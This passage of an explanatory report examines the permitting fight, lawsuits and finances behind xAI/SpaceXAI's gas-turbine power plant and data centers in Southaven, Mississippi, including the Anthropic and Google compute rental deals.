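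The comment period opened on January 16, eight days after the governor announced MACROHARDRR, according to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's (MDEQ) site record. The same record shows that MZX Tech had held a general construction permit for the site since October 10, 2025. MDEQ's guidance for data centers lists construction stormwater coverage separately from the air permit, so the construction permit did not authorize the turbines.

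### The public hearing in February

A couple hundred people came to the public hearing in Southaven on February 17. It lasted two and a half hours, and nobody spoke in favor of the permit, according to Our Tupelo's *Public gives resounding ‘no’ to proposed xAI Southaven permit*.

The board could legally consider only some of what residents said. Under MDEQ's instructions, comments could address air emissions, health, water and wildlife. Noise, traffic, zoning, property values and jobs were outside the review because they are matters for local authorities. Noise was one of the residents' main complaints, so the hearing could not resolve much of what had brought them there. Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, told the board in March that the permit would secure "lasting economic growth, job creation and technology leadership in Mississippi", but those benefits were also outside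 the review.

In written comments on the day of the hearing, the NAACP (2026) made three main objections to the draft:

- It left out the 27 temporary turbines already on the site.
- It played down the area's ozone problem and did not require offsets.
- It underestimated emissions of particles and formaldehyde.

The organization asked the board to order the temporary turbines shut down, withdraw the draft permit and have MDEQ prepare a new one covering every turbine on the site. It also said the board had refused requests for more time to comment.

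The letter is weaker on local health because it supports its statement about existing health disparities partly with a profile of DeSoto County, Florida, instead of DeSoto County, Mississippi. This mistake does not affect the three objections, which rest on the permit and on air quality law.

### Whether the temporary turbines should have counted

MDEQ had treated the two sets of turbines as separate from the beginning. In the July 2025 letter that exempted the temporary ones, Whitlock called the permanent plant a "separate standalone" project. But the two projects had the same owner, address and customer, and air regulators normally treat equipment under common control at one site as a single source.

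The separation therefore depends on the temporary turbines being mobile sources, which do not count toward a stationary plant's emissions. If they are legally stationary, the site was not greenfield in January 2026, because it already had a power plant with hundreds of megawatts of capacity. The modeling should then have included any of those turbines that would run alongside the new ones.

MDEQ's best reply is that the permanent turbines would replace the temporary ones, so counting both would overstate the long-term pollution. Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines* also describes them as replacements for the 27 temporary turbines. This answers the objection for the years after the changeover, but both sets could be running during it. The objection became stronger after the vote because the number of temporary turbines grew from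 27 to 69 by July.

### The vote on March 10

MDEQ announced the board's meeting on March 5 and published its response to the public comments on Saturday, March 7, according to the NAACP's *Letter of Protest regarding Election Day Hearing for Final Decision* (2026). The board met on Tuesday, March 10, the day of Mississippi's primary elections, in Jackson, about three hours' drive from Southaven. Abre' Conner, who directs the NAACP's environmental justice center, said MDEQ was making residents choose between voting and protecting their air.

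Chris Wells, MDEQ's executive director, replied that the board always meets on the second Tuesday of the month and had received all the comments. Neither point answered the complaint. According to SELC, board members had only days to read the 1,600-page document setting out the public's opposition. The next regular meeting would have been on April 14, more than three months before the first temporary turbines reached their one-year limit. Waiting would have given the company less time to build, but the law did not require a decision in March.

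At the meeting, Jaricus Whitlock, the head of MDEQ's Air Division, testified that the new turbines would keep the area in compliance with national air quality standards. He said MDEQ's modeling staff and the EPA's southeastern office had "thoroughly scrutinized" the analysis. Mayo told the board that the permit met all state and federal requirements and "goes above and beyond what is required by law". He also said xAI had "advanced emission controls on all of our turbines". This fairly describes the permanent turbines but overstates the controls on the TM2500s then running in Southaven, which had only water injection.

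Residents doubted that the company would follow the permit. Jason Haley, who can see the site from his backyard, said people could reach xAI only through the mayor. He played the board a recording of the turbines' hum. KeShaun Pearson, the director of Memphis Communities Against Pollution, called it irresponsible to fast-track a permit without proper vetting.

All six members present voted for the permit, and a seventh, from the State Oil and Gas Board, was absent. News reports say the permit board has seven members, so the governor's two appointees apparently took no part in the decision. The permit requires the controls on the new turbines and modeling of their emissions, according to Mississippi Free Press.

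### The challenge over modeling and offsets

On April 9, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) challenged the permit on behalf of the NAACP, Young, Gifted & Green and the Safe and Sound Coalition, the group Shannon Samsa had founded in Southaven. SELC's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI's personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026) presents two technical arguments and a complaint about the speed of the process. SELC also asked for a hearing, according to Canary Media's *Elon Musk's xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*.

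SELC argued first that the permit relied largely on xAI's own modeling, which "minimized or outright ignored" pollution from the plant and from other sources nearby. Our Tupelo reported that MDEQ and the EPA had done the modeling, but Whitlock's words and the consultants' documents suggest that the company supplied the analysis and the agencies reviewed it. This arrangement is usual and doesn't make the results wrong. The EPA's review is evidence in MDEQ's favor, although EPA staff had also written about a rush. The dispute is over the model's inputs, such as which neighboring polluters it includes. The board was not well placed to settle that in March because it had had the public's comments for only three days.

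The argument about offsets depends on the difference between the area's measured air quality and its official classification. In 2012 the EPA designated part of DeSoto County, along with Shelby County in Tennessee and Crittenden County in Arkansas, as failing the ozone standard of 0.075 parts per million. On April 8, 2016, it reclassified the DeSoto portion as meeting that standard, according to MDEQ's *DeSoto County, MS 2nd 10-Year Maintenance Plan* (2025). The EPA had by then adopted a stricter standard of 0.070 parts per million.

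SELC and the NAACP say that the Memphis area, including Southaven, currently violates the federal standard. This is consistent with the three years of excessive ozone in Memphis that environmental groups cited in 2024. But an area's classification stays the same until the EPA acts, even if monitors record high ozone, so an area can have unhealthy ozone levels and still come under PSD.

MDEQ would have the better case if only the federal classification mattered. SELC argues that Mississippi's own rules require offsets when an area is failing the standard, whatever its classification, so the dispute depends on the wording of a state rule. The measured violation also makes Whitlock's assurance about "compliance" harder to interpret. The assurance could well be correct for nitrogen dioxide or particles, but a new plant can't keep the area within an ozone limit that the area already exceeds.

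Offsets would have been a substantial burden. Federal law requires at least 1.1 tons of reductions for each new ton in areas with the mildest official ozone problem, so xAI would have needed about 466 tons of nitrogen oxide reductions from other polluters. The environmental groups calculated in 2024 that a source emitting 130 tons would have ranked ninth in Shelby County, so only a few local companies could have supplied reductions that large. xAI might have had to pay for controls at another large plant, build a smaller plant of its own or wait.

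### The November hearing and the route to court

The board heard the challenge on November 9 and 10 in an evidentiary hearing, which is closer to a trial than the February meeting was. In such a hearing, the parties present evidence and witnesses, and the board then makes its final decision. While the hearing was under way, Yepez (2026) called it a "fact-finding mission" in *Air permit being discussed for Mississippi SpaceXAI*.

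After two days of testimony, the board upheld the permit for all 41 turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*). According to The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits*, MDEQ "ruled in favor of itself" by finding that it had made no mistake. The Permit Board, which made the ruling, is formally separate from MDEQ, but it was reviewing its own decision with MDEQ employees as its staff, so the criticism has some force. The ruling shows that the opponents did not persuade the board, but it is weaker evidence that an independent judge would agree with it.

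Ten days earlier, on October 30, a federal judge had disagreed with MDEQ's reading of the rules in the separate lawsuit over the temporary turbines. The judge found that SpaceX had likely violated Mississippi's air regulations even though the state had allowed the turbines, according to The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed*. The ruling did not decide whether the permanent permit was valid, but it supported the premise of the NAACP's objection that MDEQ should have counted the temporary turbines.

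Opponents who lose before the board can appeal to the chancery court in the county where the project is, which for this plant is DeSoto County. MDEQ's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) describes this procedure for another company's permit. Mississippi courts generally work from the board's record and overturn a decision only if it lacks substantial evidence, is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's powers or violates someone's rights. The modeling argument would be difficult to win on appeal because both sides have experts and a court will not usually choose between them. The offsets argument has a better chance because it is about what a rule means.

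The company had more at stake in November than in March. In July, SpaceXAI, as xAI was by then called, had agreed with MDEQ to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). Without the permit, it would have had no authorized way to generate electricity on the site once they were removed.

### What the plant means for the public grid

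MDEQ's documents describe the plant as "behind-the-meter", meaning its electricity goes directly to the company's own data centers instead of through a utility. The company pays for the turbines and their fuel, so a utility does not have to build 1.2 GW of new generation for the data centers and charge its other customers for it. This is the strongest argument that the plant protects household electricity bills.

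The protection covers only the demand that the plant can meet. The 69 temporary turbines had a capacity of about 1,775 MW in July, and the permanent ones will have about 1,200 MW. Replacing the temporary turbines with the permanent ones would therefore reduce the site's capacity by about 575 MW, or almost a third, while the company is adding buildings. By Epoch AI's ratios, 1,200 MW is enough for about 860 MW of IT power with no turbines in reserve. That is less than half of the 2 GW Musk announced in January, if he meant IT power. His figure also included Colossus 1, which has its own grid supply.

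According to the application, the plant would supply the data center in Tennessee. After the announcement of MACROHARDRR, Mississippi Free Press reported that xAI had not said how it would power the new building. Our Tupelo wrote that the turbines would power the company's data centers on both sides of the state line. MACROHARDRR is close enough for the plant to supply it, but the plant's 1.2 GW would then have to power more computers. Growth beyond that capacity would require electricity from the grid or more turbines, which would need another permit.

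The plant may also need outside power at times. DeSoto County News reported that the design has no black-start engines, the small generators that restart a power plant after a complete shutdown. The turbines would have to restart with electricity from the grid or from batteries. If the company also wants a utility to supply backup power when turbines fail, the utility must keep enough capacity available even in months when the data centers use none of it.

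If the sites come to rely on the grid, other customers could bear costs in two main ways. The first is by helping to pay for new lines and substations. In Memphis, MLGW expected revenue from xAI's electricity use to offset the utility's share of the first substation, but that will happen only if the data center keeps buying enough power.

The second is a customer that leaves early or uses less than it promised. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on equipment for a data center and plans to recover the money in equal parts over 30 years. If the data center closes after ten years, $400 million remains unrecovered, and the utility will probably ask its regulators to let it charge its other customers. Contracts can prevent this with minimum monthly payments, exit fees or upfront payments. The air permit contains no such protection because the Permit Board's review does not cover electricity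 prices.

Gas prices are a smaller concern. The application's greenhouse gas total implies that the plant would burn about 280,000 million Btu of gas a day at full output. That is about 0.3% of American gas consumption, too little to have much effect on national prices. The plant's demand could affect local prices more in very cold weather, when homes and other gas-fired power plants compete for the same pipeline capacity.

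## February to June 2026: SpaceX buys xAI and rents out computing capacity

### The new owner

On February 2, 2026, less than four weeks after Reeves announced the $20 billion investment, SpaceX acquired xAI. It paid in its own shares, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI and ended up with about 19 million SpaceX shares, according to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla's Terafab deal is far from done*.

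SpaceX then confidentially filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public, as Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public* noted, and published a version on May 20. The shares began trading on June 12, and the offering raised $75 billion. SpaceX offered retail investors in the European Union up to 55.6 million shares at no more than $162 each, according to its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026).

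After the acquisition, the Southaven project had a much larger company to pay for it. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June 1 version of the prospectus, reports xAI's business as an "AI segment" that includes the social network X. In 2025 that segment had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion, so the $20 billion announced in Mississippi was more than six times its annual revenue. SpaceX as a whole had revenue of $18.7 billion. Its connectivity business, mainly the Starlink satellite internet service, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, less than the AI segment's loss.

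SpaceX therefore needed outside money even before the share sale. By the end of April it had borrowed $20 billion through a bridge loan, a short-term loan that companies usually repay from later fundraising. The loan was the same size as the Mississippi investment, but it was for SpaceX as a whole.

Control of the project hardly changed, because Musk ran both companies. Futurum Group puts his share of the votes in SpaceX at 85%. Mississippi's tax approvals name MZX Tech, which remained a subsidiary, so the state and the county were still dealing with the same legal entity.

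### Turbines and lawsuits in the prospectus

SpaceX told investors that it relies "significantly" on natural gas and gas turbines to power its data centers, so its growth depends on affordable gas, a supply of turbines and a "regulatory environment that permits and supports the use of natural gas". It also said that permitting could cause delays and that it may face environmental lawsuits.

The NAACP had sued over the Southaven turbines in April, and opponents were challenging the permit for the permanent plant, so this risk was not remote, unlike many that companies list in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later claims by shareholders. SpaceX kept buying turbines anyway. Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO filing reveals nearly 3 billion investment in gas turbines* reports the nearly $3 billion figure from the May filing.

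In the prospectus, SpaceX also promised to pay for all new power delivery infrastructure for its data centers so that ordinary households don't have to. That would cover new lines and substations, though a pledge to investors protects a utility less than a contract with minimum payments.

### Capital spending

SpaceX's capital spending on AI was $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and roughly double that in the second, according to results cited by the venture capitalist Tunguz. Capital spending covers long-lasting assets such as buildings, turbines and chips.

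| Period | AI capital spending | Share of SpaceX's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $12.7 billion | 61% |
| January to March 2026 | $7.7 billion | 76% |
| April to June 2026 | $15.8 billion | 86% |

SpaceX spent $23.6 billion on AI in the first half of 2026, which makes the $20 billion figure for Mississippi much more believable than it was in January. However, the total covers the company's whole AI segment, including the Tulane Road building in Tennessee, so it does not show that SpaceX spent $20 billion in Mississippi.

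The $75 billion from the share offering would pay for about 14 months of AI spending at the second quarter's pace. The prospectus lists AI computing first among the intended uses, followed by rockets and satellites, but sets no amount for any of them and leaves management "significant flexibility".

SpaceX also had no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers and bought its GPUs through individual purchase orders, so it could slow its spending in Southaven by ordering fewer.

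### The Anthropic contract

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity became available. It can use about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with other processors, storage and networking. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data.

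The agreements cover both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, which has about 230,000 GPUs, so about 95,000 of the GPUs it rents should be at Colossus 2. If SpaceX completed the expansion described in its prospectus, as Epoch AI believes it did, that would be a little over a fifth of the 440,000 GPUs Colossus 2 had by June. SpaceX did not say which buildings Anthropic uses, so these GPUs could be in Memphis, Southaven or both.

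According to the May 20 prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The June 1 version adds that they can do so only after an initial three-month period. Either the companies changed the terms or SpaceX described them more fully the second time.

Anthropic's payments from July 2026 through May 2029 would total $43.75 billion at the full rate, but the guaranteed amount is far smaller. If the initial period began in early May and neither side could give notice before it ended, the agreement could have ended in early November at the earliest. Anthropic would by then have paid about $5 billion at the full rate, plus the reduced fees for May and June. Since then, each company has been assured of only about three more months of the agreement at any given time.

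The data centers' largest known tenant can leave with 90 days' notice, which adds to the risk that a utility will not recover what it spends on them. Given the demand for computing capacity, SpaceX could probably use the chips itself or find another customer, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

### Other customers

Google is the second large customer. It rents about 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, according to *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026), which also lists Google among the tenants of the Memphis-area sites.

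| Customer | GPUs | Monthly fee | Fee per GPU per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 325,000 | $1.25 billion | about $3,850 |
| Google | 110,000 | $0.92 billion | about $8,360 |

Google's rate is more than twice Anthropic's, probably because most of Anthropic's GPUs are the older ones at Colossus 1. If Anthropic paid Google's rate for its 95,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, they would cost about $795 million a month. The remaining $455 million would come to just under $2,000 a month for each GPU at Colossus 1, or about $2.70 an hour.

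Cursor, an AI coding tool, also uses Colossus 2. In April, SpaceX agreed to provide computing capacity to Cursor's maker, Anysphere, and obtained an option to buy the company. By the end of June, SpaceX had agreed to buy Anysphere for $60 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which makes Cursor more like an internal user than a tenant. Reflection AI, another AI developer, is also a customer, according to ICT Business.

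In its first results after the share offering, SpaceX reported second-quarter AI revenue of $2.56 billion, up from $737 million a year earlier, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). SiliconANGLE attributes $1.6 billion of that, more than half, to the new cloud agreements. SpaceX as a whole still lost $541 million, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026).

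SiliconANGLE also reported that the agreements SpaceX signed that quarter carry $14.1 billion in contracted sales. That is less than a fifth of the about $74 billion that Anthropic and Google would pay if both contracts ran to the end. The difference is most likely due to the right to cancel, because companies normally count only the revenue that a customer is obliged to pay.

The AI segment had an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the quarter but positive adjusted EBITDA of $1.15 billion. Adjusted EBITDA leaves out depreciation, the accounting charge for equipment losing value as it ages. Depreciation is a real and very large cost for a business whose assets are largely chips, so the operating loss is the better measure of the segment's performance.

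### What is left for Grok

In December 2025, Musk presented MACROHARDRR as an addition to xAI's own training capacity. By June 2026, that was only partly true, because SpaceX was also renting computing capacity to customers. SpaceX told investors that it was training Grok-5 at Colossus 2 and had enough capacity for both its own models and its customers.

The numbers are consistent with this, but Grok would have only a minority of the chips. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together had about 670,000 GPUs in June. Anthropic and Google rent 435,000 of them, or about 65%, if all of Google's are at these sites. That would leave about 235,000 for Grok, Cursor and any smaller customers, unless SpaceX has added more since. The remaining chips would all be at Colossus 2 and therefore fairly new, so Grok's share of the computing power should be larger than its share of the chips.

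SpaceX says renting keeps it flexible because it can take capacity back for its own projects. PitchBook, a firm that analyzes private companies, argues in Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* that SpaceX is earning money from "dormant capacity" and that its infrastructure is valuable whether or not Grok succeeds. Both explanations are plausible, but a company that urgently needed every chip for Grok probably wouldn't rent so many to a direct competitor. SpaceX also has multi-year cloud contracts it can't cancel, so it is paying other companies for some computing while it rents out its own.

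Macrohard, the software project the building is named after, was probably not a large user either. Electrek found that in May SpaceX still described it as being in its "very early stages".

Rent from established companies benefits Mississippi by giving the data centers an income that does not depend on Grok's popularity. The state incentive is for companies that own or operate a data center, so having tenants should not affect it. But the state backed what officials had described as xAI's own supercomputer, and the project's future now depends partly on decisions at Anthropic and Google.

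Renting out computing capacity also changes the value of the turbines. By Epoch AI's ratios, Anthropic's GPUs need roughly 560 MW of IT power, so the $15 billion a year it pays comes to about $27 million per megawatt. That is more than twice Cleanview's general estimate for AI data centers and slightly above the top of Modo Energy's range. A delay when xAI started the turbines in 2025 would mainly have held back its own models, but by the summer of 2026 a loss of power could also cost it rent.

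### What a megawatt costs

SpaceX's figure for the cost of Colossus 2 is far lower than Epoch AI's, mainly because it leaves out the chips. In the first draft of its prospectus, SpaceX gave $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two groups of computers, compared with an industry benchmark of about $12.3 million. Epoch AI's model implies about $38 million per megawatt.

SpaceX called its figure "data center construction costs", which suggests buildings, wiring and cooling. The arithmetic supports that reading:

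1. The first two groups have 430 MW of server power, so at $2.7 million per megawatt they cost about $1.16 billion.
2. They contain about 220,000 processors, which leaves less than $5,300 per processor for everything, including the cooling and the building.
3. Epoch AI estimates that a typical AI data center needs $30 million of computing hardware per megawatt of server power. For 430 MW that would be $12.9 billion, or nearly $59,000 per processor.

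The benchmark SpaceX used for comparison, $12.3 million per megawatt, supports the same conclusion because it is close to Epoch AI's estimate of about $14 million per megawatt for everything other than computing hardware.

Even as a construction cost, $2.7 million is very low. SpaceX saved money by moving into existing buildings, but the figure may also exclude the power supply. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, mainly batteries for its data centers, according to Electrek. That is more than 40% of the $1.16 billion, though some of the batteries may have gone to Colossus 1.

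The draft's $2.7 million figure was for "MACROHARD", then SpaceX's name for all of Colossus 2, not for the MACROHARDRR building alone. In a later draft, SpaceX changed the name to Colossus II and replaced the figure with a statement that its costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks". It did not explain why it removed the figure.

Heffernan reports that Epoch AI estimates the total cost of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 at $48.7 billion for 1.29 GW of IT power, or about $38 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's entry for Colossus 2 gives $35.8 billion for 946 MW, which is about the same rate. The estimated cost per megawatt barely changes from one stage of construction to the next, so Epoch AI, which has not seen SpaceX's bills, is evidently multiplying capacity by a standard rate.

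SpaceX's accounts show that it spent $36.3 billion on AI from January 2025 to June 2026, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2. The match is partly coincidental, because SpaceX's total also includes Colossus 1 and other AI spending. Epoch AI's rate is a little too high if SpaceX had paid for all the equipment at Colossus 2 by the end of June, but it could be right if SpaceX leased some of the equipment or still owed money for it. Either way, the accounts rule out anything close to $2.7 million per megawatt with chips included.

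### What $20 billion buys

At Epoch AI's rate, $20 billion buys about 530 MW of IT power, slightly more than the first two groups of computers at Colossus 2 combined. A second estimate keeps Epoch AI's price for computing hardware but uses SpaceX's much lower construction cost. The third row of the table assumes that the $20 billion does not include chips.

| Assumption | Cost per MW of IT power | IT power for $20 billion |
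|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's rate | $37.8 million | 530 MW |
| Epoch AI's hardware cost, SpaceX's construction cost | $28.7 million | 700 MW |
| SpaceX's construction cost alone | $2.4 million | 8,400 MW |

The last result is more than four times the 2 GW that Musk announced for all sites combined, so the $20 billion almost certainly includes chips. A reasonable estimate is therefore that the Mississippi investment pays for 530 to 700 MW. If the $20 billion also had to cover the nearly $3 billion for turbines, Epoch AI's rate would give about 450 MW.

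Cooling and losses raise 530 MW of IT power to about 740 MW of total demand at full load. The 1.2 GW permanent plant could supply that, but would have less than 500 MW left for the Tulane Road building and spare turbines.

If Musk's 2 GW referred to IT power, xAI still had about 1.4 GW to add as of autumn 2025. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, that capacity would cost about $53 billion, and the $20 billion announced in January would cover less than two fifths of it. Either xAI expected to put most of the new computers in Tennessee, or the "more than $20 billion" was only the first part of its spending in Mississippi.

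### The claim of a one-month payback

PitchBook combined the deleted $2.7 million figure with Anthropic's monthly payment and concluded that SpaceX would recover its AI infrastructure spending in under a month. The arithmetic is correct, since the $1.16 billion cost is about 93% of the $1.25 billion monthly payment. PitchBook added that payback would take 2.2 months even at double the cost, but twice $1.16 billion would take 1.9 months to recover. A 2.2-month payback would fit 1 GW of capacity at the original cost.

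The comparison is invalid because it leaves out the chips, which are most of the cost and the main thing Anthropic is paying for. It also compares the cost of one group of machines with the rent for another, since the $2.7 million applies only to Colossus 2 and about 70% of Anthropic's GPUs are at Colossus 1.

A fairer calculation uses the full cost of the capacity Anthropic rents. At Epoch AI's rate, 560 MW costs about $21 billion, which SpaceX would recover in about 17 months at $1.25 billion a month. At SpaceX's lower construction cost, recovery would take about 13 months. Neither figure includes operating costs. If gas, turbines, maintenance and staff took a fifth of the rent, the range would be 16 to 21 months.

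That is still a fast return on a roughly three-year contract, and PitchBook is right that the deal shows the infrastructure has commercial value of its own. But the payback requires Anthropic to stay for well over a year, and the contract guaranteed only about six months.

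## April to December 2026: the lawsuit over the temporary turbines

On April 14, 2026, the NAACP and its Mississippi State Conference sued xAI and MZX Tech over the temporary turbines at the Southaven power plant. The case, No. 3:26-cv-00074 in the federal court for the Northern District of Mississippi, is a citizen suit, in which private parties enforce the Clean Air Act against an alleged violator. The Act generally allows such suits after 60 days' notice, unless the EPA or the state is already prosecuting its own case in court. The NAACP had given notice on February 13, 60 days earlier, and neither the EPA nor the state had gone to court.

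The company and the US Justice Department each tried to have the case dismissed, and in October Chief Judge Debra Brown ruled against both. Her rulings did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

### The three claims

The NAACP alleges in its complaint that the companies built and ran a 27-turbine power plant without a Clean Air Act permit. The dispute is about whether the permit rules apply. Nobody denies that the turbines lacked a permit, since MDEQ had told xAI in July 2025 that it did not need one.

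| Claim | What the companies allegedly lacked | Why the rule would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi's air quality plan | Permits to construct and operate, and a certification of construction | The plant is a new stationary source of pollution |
| Prevention of Significant Deterioration | A federal-level construction permit, with limits based on the best available controls | The plant could emit more than 250 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, and of carbon monoxide |
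| Hazardous air pollutants | Compliance with a formaldehyde limit, emissions tests, continuous monitoring and reports | The plant could emit more than 10 tons a year of formaldehyde |

A federal court can hear the first claim, which concerns a state plan, because the EPA's approval makes such a plan enforceable under federal law.

The thresholds in the other two claims refer to a plant's potential to emit, which is roughly what it would release if every turbine ran at full output all year. The NAACP calculates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 580 tons of carbon monoxide, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde. At the concentrations xAI's consultant gave MDEQ, they could emit roughly 1,400 tons of nitrogen oxides. The difference doesn't affect the second claim, because three of the larger turbines alone could exceed its 250-ton threshold.

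The NAACP estimates that the temporary turbines could emit eight to ten times as much nitrogen oxide per megawatt as the permit allows for the permanent plant. Thirteen of the 27 had no selective catalytic reduction, and the NAACP argues that proper controls could cut their nitrogen oxides by about 90%. It also argues that the controls xAI did install do not replace a permit, because no enforceable limit requires the company to keep using them.

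An organization that sues on behalf of its members has to show that the alleged violation harms some of them, so the complaint describes several who live near the plant. One is a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines and wears earplugs at night. A couple about five and a half miles away spend less time outdoors and invite relatives over less often. The NAACP's Mississippi conference has more than 140 members in DeSoto County.

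The NAACP also says that xAI's Brent Mayo told a meeting the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1. The NAACP takes this to mean that xAI planned to use unpermitted turbines again. The remark is ambiguous, but xAI did later use them.

### What the NAACP wants from the court

The NAACP asks the court to declare that the companies violated the Act and to stop the turbines until they have permits. It also asks for an order to install the best available controls, for measures to offset the harm already done, and for civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

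The penalties would go to the US Treasury, except for up to $100,000 that could pay for health or environmental projects, according to the Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). The department calls the penalties "staggering". If the court counted three violations on every day since August 1, 2025, when the first turbines arrived, the maximum by early December 2026 would be roughly $180 million, less than five days of the rent Anthropic pays SpaceX.

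A final judgment could take years, so on May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines while the case continued. The court scheduled an evidentiary hearing on the request for August 24.

### From 27 turbines to 69

The plant grew quickly after the NAACP sued. A satellite image from April 7 shows 27 turbines, the same number as in January. On May 6, Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* reported six more large turbines, which would make 33. By June there were 57, and E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights* reported that the plaintiffs counted at least 59 in mid-June. In July there were 69, with a combined capacity of about 1,775 MW.

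That is about three times the capacity of the original 27. The 42 additional turbines average roughly 28 MW each, so most must be larger than the 16.5 MW SMT-130, the model at the original site with the stronger pollution controls. The plaintiffs raised their estimate of the plant's potential nitrogen oxide emissions to more than 5,000 tons a year, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). They raised their estimates for fine particles and formaldehyde to more than 400 and 47 tons, respectively.

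The company took a legal risk by adding turbines while a court was considering whether to stop the ones it had. But it had MDEQ's approval, its data centers were growing, and each new turbine started its own 12-month period under the state's exemption.

### The July agreed order

In July, MDEQ and MZX Tech signed an agreed order, a binding settlement under which SpaceXAI will remove all 69 turbines. Removal was to begin in August 2026 and finish by July 2027. This schedule follows from the exemption's one-year limit. The first turbines reached that limit at the start of August, and those that arrived in July 2026 will reach it in July 2027.

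MDEQ made an exception that let the company run some of the temporary turbines for another five months because the permanent ones were late, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026). A turbine that arrived in August 2025 could therefore stay until January 2027, about 17 months after it arrived.

The extension weakens MDEQ's legal position. A turbine that stays for 17 months exceeds the 12-month limits in both MDEQ's 2025 letter and the federal definition of a nonroad engine, so the agency can defend the extension only by relying on its enforcement discretion. According to Lin, MDEQ still says the temporary turbines comply with state regulations.

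According to the inventory attached to the order, the first 18 turbines were on the site by August 29, 2025, so without the extension they would have had to be removed by the end of August 2026. The extension covers only some turbines, so others may have been removed on time. However, Lin still put the total at 69 on October 21 and mentioned no removals. Lin may have been repeating the July figure, but gave no sign that the site was emptying quickly.

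The order did not end the lawsuit. A citizen suit cannot proceed when the EPA or the state is "diligently prosecuting" the violator in court, but the order is an agreement with a regulator, not a court case. It also allows the turbines to keep running for up to a year, while the NAACP wants them to stop until they have permits.

### The company's defenses

xAI asked the court to dismiss the case on June 15. A motion of this kind tests whether the claims are legally valid if the alleged facts are true, so the company's arguments were about law:

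- The turbines are "mobile sources", which need no permit under Mississippi's plan. Each one sits on a trailer, and MDEQ had agreed in writing.
- The NAACP may not sue on its members' behalf.
- Citizen suits are unconstitutional, because they let private groups use power that belongs to the government.

xAI had some reason to rely on MDEQ's letter, which it received before the first turbines arrived, although the project later became several times larger.

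The federal performance standards weaken the mobile-source argument because they treat even a turbine on a trailer as stationary, as opponents had pointed out in Memphis. The rule on turbines' hazardous pollutants, the basis of the third claim, has a similar test, and neither rule exempts a turbine that stays for less than a year. That leaves xAI with MDEQ's narrower argument that "mobile sources" has a broader meaning in Mississippi's plan.

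The argument about members concerns the Act's wording, which allows a person to sue "on his own behalf". xAI argued that the NAACP was suing for other people, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). This was hard to defend because environmental groups have brought citizen suits for their members for decades. Friends of the Earth, a membership organization, was the plaintiff in the Supreme Court's leading case on penalties in such suits.

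In its constitutional defense, xAI argued that enforcing federal law is part of the executive power, which Article II gives to the president. It also invoked the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress can hand government power to private parties.

The NAACP replied on July 10 that the text of the Act and older common law supported its right to sue and that no court had ruled otherwise, according to MLex's *NAACP defends US case against xAI over air pollution* (2026). Two weeks later, the company accused the NAACP of interfering with permitting and enforcement decisions that Congress had left to the agencies, according to MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). But Congress also wrote the citizen-suit provision, which is of little use if private parties can sue only when regulators agree with them.

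### The Justice Department's claim that it can end the case

The Justice Department filed its own motion on the same day as xAI. It asked to join the case as a plaintiff, on the NAACP's side of the lawsuit, and then to dismiss it with prejudice, which would prevent the NAACP from bringing the same claims again. The Department of Justice reasoned as follows:

1. The government has a right to intervene in any citizen suit at any time.
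2. A party that intervenes by right has the same procedural powers as an original party.
3. Federal court rules let a plaintiff drop a case without the judge's permission until the defendant answers the complaint or asks for summary judgment. xAI had done neither.
4. The government is the Act's primary enforcer, so its decision to drop the case ends it for the NAACP too.

The last step is the weakest, because a plaintiff can ordinarily drop only its own claims. To support it, the department cited *Gwaltney*, a 1987 Supreme Court decision about the Clean Water Act, a similar law. The court wrote that citizen suits are meant to supplement government enforcement, not replace it. It gave the example of a regulator that orders a polluter to comply and agrees not to seek penalties. If private parties could then sue for those penalties, the court reasoned, the regulator would lose much of its discretion.

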